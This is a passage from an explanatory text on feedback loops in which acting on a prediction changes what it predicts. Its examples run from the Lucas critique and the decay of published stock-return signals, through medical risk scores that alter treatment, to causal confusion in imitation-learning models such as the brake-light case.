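| 3 | 6% | 5% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 2 | 0.25 |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 2 | 0 |

To keep the gain at 2 points, the planner would have to raise inflation by another 2 points every year. If he returned to 2% after people had come to expect 6%, output would fall 2 points below normal. If people had believed his announcement from the start, he would have had no gain even in the first year.

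A statistician who refitted the model after the change would find an intercept of −3 instead of −1. The equation that includes expected inflation would stay the same, which is why Lucas's followers wanted models built from people's aims, expectations and constraints. In Lucas's theory of output, even the 0.5 could change. Where inflation is erratic, a firm that can charge more is less likely to conclude that demand for its product has risen, so the same inflation surprise has less effect on output.

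The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. In the 1970s both were high for several years. *Gears vs Behavior* attributes this to central banks that pursued more inflation and to people who came to expect it. Rises in the price of oil that decade would also have raised both inflation and unemployment, so the breakdown alone is weak evidence for this explanation. But the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already predicted, from simple models of what individuals expect, that the pattern would fail if people could foresee the inflation.

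### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the more familiar version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. Lucas gives a mechanism: people revise their expectations and decisions when policy changes. His planner gets exactly the 6% inflation he wants but is wrong about what it will do. He is not using inflation as a stand-in for something he cannot measure. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is about an indicator that stops tracking what its user cares about.

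Goodhart's statement also applies when no one learns or adapts. If a farmer waters his lawn to make it rain, because wet lawns and rain go together, the regularity will collapse even though no one has adapted to it. The employer's bonus fits both arguments, because it targets an indicator, as the farmer's watering does, and his staff respond to the rule.

### Did the relations shift?

Lucas's argument shows that a relation can shift when policy changes, but not how often or by how much. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one gave. They found almost no articles that supported the critique with data.

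Ericsson and Irons also tested the critique on the demand for money in the United Kingdom. They tested for super exogeneity, which requires, among other things, that a relation's coefficients stay the same when its inputs start to behave differently. An economist estimates how the amount of money people hold depends on variables such as income and interest rates, looks for dates when a new policy changed how those variables behaved, and checks whether the coefficients changed too. In the planner's case, the test should detect the change in the intercept from −1 to −3. In the British data the coefficients stayed stable, and Ericsson and Irons report that numerous studies of other economic relations also refute the critique.

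One reply is that the tests can miss real shifts. If the planner had raised inflation only from 2% to 2.5%, the intercept would have moved by a quarter of a point, which ordinary fluctuations in output could easily hide. Standard tests may also assume that random disturbances are as large after a policy change as before it. In the United States the disturbances became smaller, and in simulations the tests then often fail to detect a break. Estimates for a widely used model of American supply and demand support the critique once they allow for the smaller disturbances.

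Economists responded to the critique by building models in which people look ahead and optimize, with mixed results. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) compared these models with older ones that only extrapolate from the past. They present evidence that some of the forward-looking models may be less stable than the older ones when monetary policy changes, and these models also fit the data worse. Including expectations helps only if the model is roughly right about how people form them.

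### Trading signals after publication

In financial markets it is easier to tell when people could have learned a rule. Academic journals have published hundreds of signals that seem to forecast which shares will outperform others, such as a low price relative to a company's book value or a strong rise over the past year. Results for individual signals conflict. For example, returns from buying recent winners rose after researchers described the pattern in 1993, while funds that bought small or cheap companies stopped beating the market.

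McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from 80 studies. For most signals, they ranked shares every month, bought the 20% with the highest forecast returns and sold short the 20% with the lowest. They compared the returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of those data and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication, up to 2013. Different explanations of why a signal worked predict different patterns across these periods.

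| Why the signal worked | Return in the gap | Return after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Luck or selective reporting | Falls to zero | Stays at zero |
| Reward for bearing risk | No change | No change |
| Wrong prices that readers then correct | No change | Falls |
| Average of 97 signals | 26% lower | 58% lower |

The average return in the original samples was 0.58% a month. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26% of it to statistical bias, as when researchers try many signals and publish those that happened to do well. The 26% is an upper limit because some investors may have learned of a signal and traded on it before publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that publication removed at least another 32% of the original return. They reject both the hypothesis that publication has no effect and the hypothesis that returns vanish afterwards.

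The split between bias and trading depends on the method. The simple averages for the three periods are 0.582%, 0.402% and 0.264%. They give a fall of 55% after publication, with 24 points of it due to publication instead of 32. McLean and Pontiff also compared each signal with the average of all signals in the same month, which removes general trends such as cheaper trading. That method gives a fall of 53%, with about 23 points of it due to publication.

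The timing of the decline also fits investors who learn gradually better than it fits luck. If luck explained the original returns, they should have fallen as soon as the original data ended, but they were about as high over the next 12 months. They then fell by more than 0.20 percentage points and stayed there for two years after publication. In the third and fourth years they were more than 0.40 points below their original level, and in the fifth year only 0.21 points below it. McLean and Pontiff warn against reading much into such fine divisions of time.

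Other evidence also points to informed trading. After a signal was published, investors traded the relevant shares more, and short selling rose in the shares predicted to do poorly relative to those predicted to do well. Returns after publication were also lower for signals based on large, easily traded shares with little company-specific risk, which competitors can trade most cheaply. That pattern would be surprising if the returns had been a fair reward for risk.

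### Where returns fell less

If publication informs investors everywhere, signals should weaken in other countries too. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading keep markets separate and that most signals reflect wrong prices. Returns in a single small market are noisy, so a decline there could go undetected, but noise is less likely to explain the same result in 38 markets.

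*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 153 signals in 93 countries. Most of the signals kept working in new data, but the strongest weakened after publication, in a way that suggests investors were learning the signals' true value.

Signals found by a computer search of past data, which no journal had published, also weakened. They kept on average 51% of their original return afterwards, compared with 53% for published signals. This makes it unlikely that journal readers cause most of the decline, unless large funds run the same searches. The similarity may also mean that academic research is itself a kind of search through past data.

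*Why and how systematic strategies decay* measures the decline with the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. With each later year of publication, signals lose about five percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio, and the publication year alone explains 30% of the differences in this loss between signals. Competing money could explain this pattern, because later signals face more of it. Overfitting, the fitting of a rule to accidents in past data, could also explain it, because later signals may come from more extensive searches. The other important variables, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, are related to overfitting.

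The returns available to a large investor are now small. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) finds that the median signal earned about 0.48% a month across all stocks up to 2005, but only about 0.07% after 2005 among the large companies that make up 90% of market value. The comparison changes both the period and the companies, so publication can't explain the whole difference. Many of the original returns came from small stocks, which most institutions cannot trade on a large scale. An investor whose orders would have moved those prices may never have been able to earn the returns.

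Researchers have also become more cautious about inferring competition from falling returns. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) revises an earlier manuscript that fitted a curve to declining performance and interpreted departures from the curve as crowding (too many investors in the same trade). The revised paper points out that chance can produce a similar decline, as can changes in risk, trading costs or the shares included.

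### Were the signals ever causal?

López de Prado and Zoonekynd (2025), in *Causality and Factor Investing*, accept that luck and competition may explain part of the disappointment, but they blame a deeper error. Researchers in finance rarely say what causes what, so they often control for the wrong variables. A result can pass every usual statistical test and still misrepresent what produces the returns. López de Prado and Zoonekynd call such a result a factor mirage. It can arise when a study leaves out a confounder, such as a company's debt, which may affect both its price relative to book value and its returns, or when a study controls for a collider.

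A small example shows how a collider misleads. Suppose that a share's cheapness and its return over the next month are unrelated, and that both vary around zero. At the end of the month an analyst computes a quality score equal to their sum. A regression of return on cheapness alone correctly gives a coefficient of zero. If the researcher adds the quality score, the regression fits perfectly:

return = quality − cheapness

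Among shares of the same quality, cheap ones now seem to do worse. But nobody can trade on this, because the quality score is known only after the return.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd looked for such cases in the Barra models, commercial tools that break down share returns into factors such as size and growth. They used an algorithm to infer causal graphs from 85 models, and they list 26 cases in which adding a collider reverses the sign of a coefficient while improving the fit. In the model for Chile, adding a collider to a regression that explains earnings yield changes the coefficient of growth from 0.08 to −0.03. It also raises the share of variation explained from 10% to 23%, so a researcher who chose the regression with the better fit would choose the wrong one.

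Only 13 of the 26 cases are distinct, because each appears in a long-term and a short-term version of the same model with identical figures. The cases also depend on the inferred arrows being right, and the combined graph keeps an arrow even if up to two thirds of the models lack it. The regressions explain one factor by another, so they show that the error is possible but not how many published signals failed because of it.

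McLean and Pontiff's results provide a partial test of the theory. Their portfolios each use one signal, calculated in advance, and no control variables, so controlling for a collider can't have produced the average return of 0.58%. In the original samples, the return was more than 1.5 times its standard error for 85 of the 97 signals. If most signals had resulted only from controlling for a collider, these portfolios should have earned little. Excluding the other 12 signals barely changes the declines, which are then 28% before publication and 59% after it.

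Confounding is harder to rule out. A signal can predict returns profitably without causing them if the two share a common cause. It will fail if that cause starts to work differently, and such failures may account for some of the decline. But confounding gives no obvious reason for signals to fail more often after publication, or for the remaining returns to be lower in the shares that are cheapest to trade, while competition explains both.

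A causal signal can also fail once competitors learn it. Suppose investors overreact to bad news, and a share recovers because they correct their mistake. Once enough traders know this, they buy as soon as the news comes out, and the price hardly falls. The signal fails because the traders have changed the mechanism that sets the price, and knowing the original mechanism would not have prevented this.

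### August 2007

Competition also makes funds resemble one another. McLean and Pontiff found that after publication, a signal's returns moved more closely with those of other published signals and less closely with those of signals not yet published. Funds that trade on the same research hold many of the same shares, so if one has to sell, the others lose money.

This seems to have happened in the week of 6 August 2007. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, which choose shares by computer model, had lost between 5% and 30% for the month by the following week. Many of these funds had sold short as much stock as they had bought, which should have protected them from movements in the market as a whole. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation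 moves, several days in a row". Even one such move would be practically impossible under a normal distribution, so the distribution the models had learned from the past no longer applied.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's losing shares and sells the winners short. The strategy profits when prices bounce back and loses when someone keeps selling the same shares for days, so it can be used to detect large forced sales.

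| Day in August 2007 | Return of the simulated strategy |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

In 2006 the standard deviation of the strategy's daily return had been 0.52%. The three losses add up to 6.85%, but the strategy ended the week down only 0.43%. Many real funds did worse because they reduced their positions during the losses and missed part of the recovery.

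The funds had also borrowed more as their strategies became less profitable. The simulated strategy's average return before trading costs fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. To match its 1998 return in 2007, a fund would have needed to borrow more than four times as much. A fund that bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for every dollar of its own money would have lost about 27% in the three days.

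Khandani and Lo hypothesize that a large fund or a bank's trading desk suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction.

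The square-root law shows why a fund might underestimate this risk. With the figures used for the trader, a fund that sells 4% of a day's volume lowers the price by 0.40%. If ten funds each sell that much that day, the price falls by 1.26%, assuming the law still holds for 40% of a day's volume. A fund that considers only its own sale would expect less than a third of that drop.

Several observations support the hypothesis. Stock, bond, currency and commodity markets were unremarkable on 7 and 8 August, when the strategy's extreme losses began. The losses were confined almost entirely to quantitative funds, and prices partly recovered once the selling stopped, as they would after a forced sale unrelated to news about the companies. The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was heading for collapse but far less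 money followed such strategies.

Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative and warned that they might be "far off the mark". In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions and dated the start of the selling earlier. Their simulations point to a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They infer that, starting on 8 August, firms that normally buy when others must sell withdrew for a time. Simulated portfolios based on five common valuation signals suggest that the unwinding began in July and continued until the end of the year. All of this is still inferred from prices and trades. Only the firms know who sold first and why, and Khandani and Lo thought outsiders were unlikely ever to get the records needed for a conclusive study.

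## Medical risk scores that change treatment

A medical risk score estimates the probability of a bad outcome, such as death or an emergency admission, from a patient's age, test results and history. Medicine is a good place to study what happens when people act on a prediction, because hospitals record each patient's treatment and outcome, while trading firms keep their records private. Errors also matter more in medicine, since a misleading score can lead to a patient's death.

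### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, partly so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana and co-authors explained in 2015 that doctors knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

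Invented figures make the problem clearer. Suppose that on an ordinary ward, pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care cuts the 20% to 5%. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care and nobody else does, the record shows a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without. The 5% is a correct forecast for as long as the hospital keeps its old practice. If the hospital takes it as a reason to move these patients to an ordinary ward, four times as many will die:

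P(death | asthma) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(ordinary ward)) = 0.20

In the causal graph, asthma affects death directly and also through treatment:

asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

A new admission policy changes how patients are selected for intensive care. Intensive care lies between the model's input and its target, so the separation rule gives no guarantee. Adding treatment as an input would not help, because no patient with asthma in the record stayed on an ordinary ward. The 20% therefore can't be estimated from the data.

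### A score that looks wrong because it worked

The pneumonia data came from hospitals that had no score. Once doctors use one, it affects the records. Suppose a hospital treats every patient whose score is above 30%. One group of patients has a 40% risk of dying without treatment, and treatment halves it. The hospital treats them, and 20% die. The next year, someone compares the score with the outcomes, concludes that it overestimates the risk, and retrains it.

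| Year | Score for the group | Treated? | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | No | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Every second year, 200 more of each 1,000 patients in the group die. The retrained score of 20% is the correct death rate for treated patients, but the hospital chose its threshold for untreated patients. As with the gardener who waters only when the forecast is below 5, no fixed score would come true. Training on all past years rather than just the latest would not end the swings between treatment and no treatment.

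In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) give a similar example with risks that vary smoothly between patients. Staff prevent every bad outcome that the system flags, and naive retraining then produces a model that underestimates those risks. They point out that such an alarm is meant to get staff to prevent the outcome it predicts, so matching the eventual outcome is the wrong goal for a forecast.

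Scotland's health service faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a national score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the entire population, and general practitioners can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained version 4 on records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). During those years, doctors could already see version 3 scores and act on them. If a risk factor led to high scores and closer follow-up that prevented admissions, it might look harmless in the new data, and version 4 would underestimate the risk of people who had it.

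Version 4 is otherwise the better model. The 50,000 people it rated at highest risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the 50,000 version 3 rated highest. Liley and colleagues therefore proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the hospital example, the higher score is 40%, so treatment continues. They found that showing the higher score slightly worsens the ranking of patients and the accuracy of the percentages. The old score will also keep the figure too high if the risk falls for an unrelated reason, such as a new vaccine, which they do not discuss.

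### Accurate and harmful

A score can look accurate while it harms patients, unlike the score in the retraining example, which looked wrong although it was saving lives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

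Researchers often judge such a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients, and usually measure this with the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

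Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60% and 20% do. The table compares this centre with a hospital that used to treat nobody and now treats its high-risk patients. Half of that hospital's patients have a 40% risk of dying, which treatment cuts to 20%, and the rest have a 10% risk.

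| | Radiotherapy withdrawn from patients with a poor outlook | Treatment given to patients at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 before the model | 500 | 250 |
| Deaths per 1,000 after | 600 | 150 |
| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUC after | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The harmful model's AUC rises and the beneficial model's falls, so a hospital that monitored only AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the beneficial one. AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move apart, whether because patients with a good outlook do better or because those with a poor outlook do worse.

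van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which the hospital had previously ignored, and the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. The new policy treats only the patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital treats patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, AUC cannot fall after the model comes into use. The model is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same rise in AUC would be good news.

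These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on past data, so a model can pass validation at several other hospitals and still make patients worse off when doctors act on it. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harm could occur without extreme treatment effects, and in some of the harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A calibration check, which compares predicted and observed rates, would find the error at the cancer centre, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either each group receives the same treatment as before or the change in treatment had no effect. Good calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that the model did not help in choosing treatments.

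The direction of a model's calibration error can show whether the model helped or harmed patients, though poor calibration alone doesn't. Survival below the forecast suggests harm, and survival above it suggests benefit, provided that the model was calibrated to begin with and nothing else has changed. The second condition is hard to meet because hospitals change other policies at the same time and outcomes drift for reasons unrelated to the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomizes which caregivers see the score.

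They also criticize American and European medical regulators' guidance on monitoring models after approval for focusing mostly on predictive performance. Their theorem doesn't settle how common the harm is, since doctors rarely treat everyone or no one and most models use many features. But the motive in the example is realistic, because doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

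Withholding a treatment also stops a hospital from learning that the treatment has become worthwhile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical score that rules out ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the score excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse. Later improvements in ECMO might have helped them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it would have no new cases of these patients receiving it.

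### Simulated intensive care units

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, simulated the use of risk scores with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The researchers changed some of the real outcomes, as if staff had acted on a correct warning and saved the patient. An earlier preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details.

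In the first scenario, retraining, Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death, and simulated its use in the next period before retraining it. They always set the threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. In the Boston data, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, even when staff saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients. Out of 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

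In the second scenario, a hospital first used a model that predicts acute kidney injury and then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Preventing some of these injuries also prevented deaths, so the new model was trained on patients who had dangerous test results but survived. In the third, a hospital used both models at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other prediction out of date.

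| Scenario | Measure | No action on predictions | Little action | Much action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Specificity, averaged over all retrainings | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| New model after a kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Two models at once | Effective accuracy, kidney injury | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Two models at once | Effective accuracy, death | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

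In the first two scenarios, "little" and "much" mean that staff prevented the outcome for 5% and 50% of correctly flagged patients, respectively. In the third, they mean that staff acted on 10% and 75% of correct warnings, whether or not the action helped. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that were both correct and still valid.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the third scenario, any action on one model's prediction is assumed to invalidate the other's, though in practice a treatment for the kidneys might barely change the risk of death. In the first, Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk were harmed by neglect, however effective the warnings were. This may partly explain why the loss is already large when staff save only 5% of flagged patients. But they report that retraining impairs the model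 even with little or no neglect. Some of the lost specificity may also result from successful treatment, since a patient whom staff save looks like a false alarm in the record.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gave the model an extra input showing whether staff had acted on an earlier prediction for the patient, but models tended to rely on it too much. The second removed patients from the training data if staff had acted on a prediction about them, which leaves fewer examples of severe illness. In the hospital with the 30% threshold, it would remove the whole flagged group. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record when staff act on a prediction.

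Retraining helps a model keep up with changes it didn't cause, but it can be harmful when the data changed because the model succeeded. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, and retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. The model ran only in simulation, so its predictions couldn't affect which patients doctors admitted.

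### Evidence from working hospitals

Most of the evidence for these feedback loops comes from proofs and simulations. The asthma case is real, but the researchers noticed the pattern before anyone acted on it. Liley and colleagues identified a hazard in a score that doctors use, but could not measure its size. Every general practitioner in Scotland could obtain the scores, so there was no comparable group of patients whose doctors lacked access.

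Their data suggest that a hospital can sometimes avoid the problem by not retraining. A model trained once, on data up to May 2014, predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. Patients' scores still had to be updated regularly, using the same model, as their health changed. The data cover only a few years in one country, before the pandemic.

*Validation is not enough* reports on four clinical AI systems that hospitals used for 18 to 24 months, each making between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The models and their thresholds stayed the same throughout, so any change in their behaviour came from the conditions in which they operated. This is more direct evidence than a simulation, but keeping the models fixed does not separate the effect of staff acting on the predictions from the effects of other changes, such as new kinds of patients or different record-keeping.

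A 2021 study by Wong and co-authors found that a commercial sepsis model used by many hospitals had a low AUC, meaning that it was poor at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC can mean either that a model generalizes badly or that doctors used it well and prevented the outcomes it predicted.

Few developers have collected the data needed to answer such questions. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices approved by the FDA between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any post-deployment evaluations. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* adds that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, and attributes this to a research culture that rewards building new models over maintaining old ones.

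### Forecasts under a stated treatment policy

The proposed fix is to specify which treatment a forecast assumes. "This patient has a 20% risk" is incomplete, because the risk may be 20% with treatment and 40% without it. A forecast that specifies the treatment estimates an interventional probability, such as P(death | patient's features, do(no treatment)). In the hospital example, a correct forecast of the risk without treatment would stay at 40% every year, and the hospital would keep treating.

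The right risk estimate depends on which treatment policy the hospital is considering. Boeken and colleagues define a baseline predictor as one that estimates the risk if the hospital did not use the system, and Liley and colleagues want SPARRA to estimate much the same thing. This differs from the risk if untreated, because doctors treat patients even without a score. For pneumonia patients with asthma, the baseline risk is 5%, because doctors sent them to intensive care before any model existed. The hospital would instead need the 20% risk on an ordinary ward to decide whether it is safe to treat them there.

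The untreated risk is also not always enough to choose a treatment. At the cancer centre, untreated survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones, so if the centre treated the patients with the best outlook, it would make the same mistake again. It also needs to forecast survival with treatment, which is 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. Comparing the two forecasts, radiotherapy adds nothing for the first group and 20 percentage points for the second.

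Ordinary records can support such forecasts only if they include every factor that affects both treatment and death. Suppose half of 1,000 flagged patients are frail. Without treatment, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the others would die, or 40% overall. Treatment halves both risks. Doctors can see frailty at the bedside but don't record it, and they treat 400 of the frail patients and 100 of the others.

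| | Frail patients | Other patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 400 | 100 | 130 | 26% |
| Untreated | 100 | 400 | 140 | 28% |

An analyst who uses the death rate among untreated patients to estimate the whole group's risk without treatment gets 28% instead of 40%. That is below the 30% threshold, so the hospital would stop treating the group. The treatment also looks almost useless, although it halves everyone's risk. If the hospital recorded frailty, the analyst could calculate the untreated death rates for frail and non-frail patients separately, 60% and 20%, and weight them by each type's share of the whole group to get 40%.

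The second requirement is overlap, which means that some patients of every relevant kind must go untreated, and some must be treated if the forecast is of risk with treatment. This fails for asthma, and in any year when the hospital treats everyone it flags. The hospital could use records from before it introduced the score, but only if the untreated risk has stayed the same since then. The treatment must also be the same in the records as in the forecast. Intensive care may work better in a hospital with spare beds than in one that has just begun sending many more patients there.

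Boeken and colleagues show that, without further assumptions or an experiment, records from a hospital that uses a score cannot reveal what would happen without it. Their solution requires variables that carry the score's whole effect on the outcome and that the hospital measures both with and without the score. Treatment can be such a variable. Suppose that, since the score arrived, flagged patients have died at a rate of 20% with treatment and 40% without it, and that doctors previously treated 10% of such patients. The baseline risk is then

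0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 40% = 38%

The calculation is wrong if the score also affects patients in unrecorded ways, such as by leading nurses to check on flagged patients more often. It is also wrong if unrecorded frailty affects both treatment and the risk of death, as in the previous example.

A forecast under a stated treatment policy is harder to check than an ordinary one. If the hospital treats all its flagged patients, 20% of them will die, and a correct forecast that 40% would die without treatment will look wrong when compared with the records. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that such models therefore need their own evaluation methods, and that building the models requires either large, high-quality trials with detailed patient data or records in which unmeasured confounding is implausible.

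## AI systems trained by watching and then asked to act

A medical risk score affects patients only if a doctor acts on it, but some AI systems carry out their own predictions. In imitation learning, developers record an expert doing a task, such as driving, and train a model to predict what the expert does in each situation. Then they let the model drive, and the car brakes when the model predicts that the expert would. Language models start out in a similar way, by learning to predict the next word in text that people wrote. They produce text by adding one predicted word after another.

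When a model trained by watching an expert starts to act, its own actions lead it into situations that differ from those in the training record, which the expert's actions helped to produce. A good driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so the record has few examples of how to steer back from it. A model that drifts there is likely to make another mistake, which takes it into even less familiar situations.

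Some differences between training and use are mundane. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained models to play 3D video games from recordings of people playing. Early versions did much better on recordings than in live games. Only the recordings had gone through video compression. Training and live play also used different functions to shrink each image, and the results looked the same to a person but affected the network differently. Engineers can fix such problems by making the inputs match. A model is harder to fix when its own actions change the relation between an input and the right action.

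### The brake light

The standard example comes from de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine's *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). One driving model gets images of the road and the dashboard, and another gets the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly even though it has more information than the second. This is called causal confusion, which happens when a learned model treats something correlated with its target as a cause of it.

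To see why training favours the light, suppose that a driver brakes 10% of the time and a camera takes ten pictures a second. If he is braking in one picture, there is a 95% chance that he is still braking in the next. A model that uses the light to repeat his last action is wrong only when he starts or stops braking. Each happens in 0.5% of pictures, so the model is right 99% of the time. A model that predicts braking from the road and is right 97% of the time makes three times as many errors. But when the copying model takes over the car, the light is off, so the model doesn't brake, which keeps the light off and means the model never brakes.

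At twenty frames a second, the copying model's error rate on the same driving would be only 0.5%. Yue and colleagues, who record at that rate, note that copying past actions becomes a worse problem at higher frame rates.

The separation rule gives the same verdict. The graph for the human driver, somewhat simplified, is

hazard → earlier braking → brake light

hazard → braking now

When the model takes over the driving, it changes how the earlier braking is determined. That braking is now a collider, because both the change of driver and the hazard affect it. The brake light is an effect of the braking, so a model that uses the light as an input opens a path from the change of driver, through the hazard, to the target. Using the hazard as an input closes that path.

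De Haan and colleagues ran experiments with the same structure as the brake light example. They used five standard test problems: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each problem, the model's input included the expert's previous action, which the games showed as a number on the screen. In the other version, the games had no number, and random noise replaced the previous action in the car and robot problems. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

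All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations not used in training. When they took control, the models given the previous action as an input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

De Haan and colleagues added the misleading input on purpose, so their experiments don't show how often the problem arises by itself. They cite earlier work on that question by Wang and co-authors, who trained models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's recent path.

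| | With recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The recent path is useful to a driver, but it also shows what the driver has just been doing. The collision figures have wide margins of error, and Wang and co-authors did not themselves attribute the result to causal confusion. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, though, because it would have raised the prediction error on unseen demonstrations.

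Hiding the previous action is the obvious remedy, but past actions can also be useful. Yue and colleagues found that their models played more like people when given their own past actions, because they learned to hold a key down for several frames before switching. When the input is a real camera image, a developer may also not know what to hide.

De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets to see which scored best. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so they estimated each input's contribution separately instead of testing every subset. On the hill and hopping robot tasks, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the right inputs. The method needs inputs that each describe one thing, and it worked less well when the researchers mixed them. The network must also be able to act, because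 the light can't be distinguished from the hazard using the recordings alone.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An expert often knows something that a model trained to imitate them cannot observe. Suppose that on each trip one of two roads into town is closed, with equal chances for each. An expert who has heard the traffic news always takes the open road. A model trained on thousands of these trips, without the news, learns that the expert goes left half the time and always arrives.

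Now the model has to choose. It gives each road a probability of one half, picks at random, and goes left. If it then uses the same learned probabilities to predict what will happen, it concludes that the left road is open:

P(left road open | driver goes left) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

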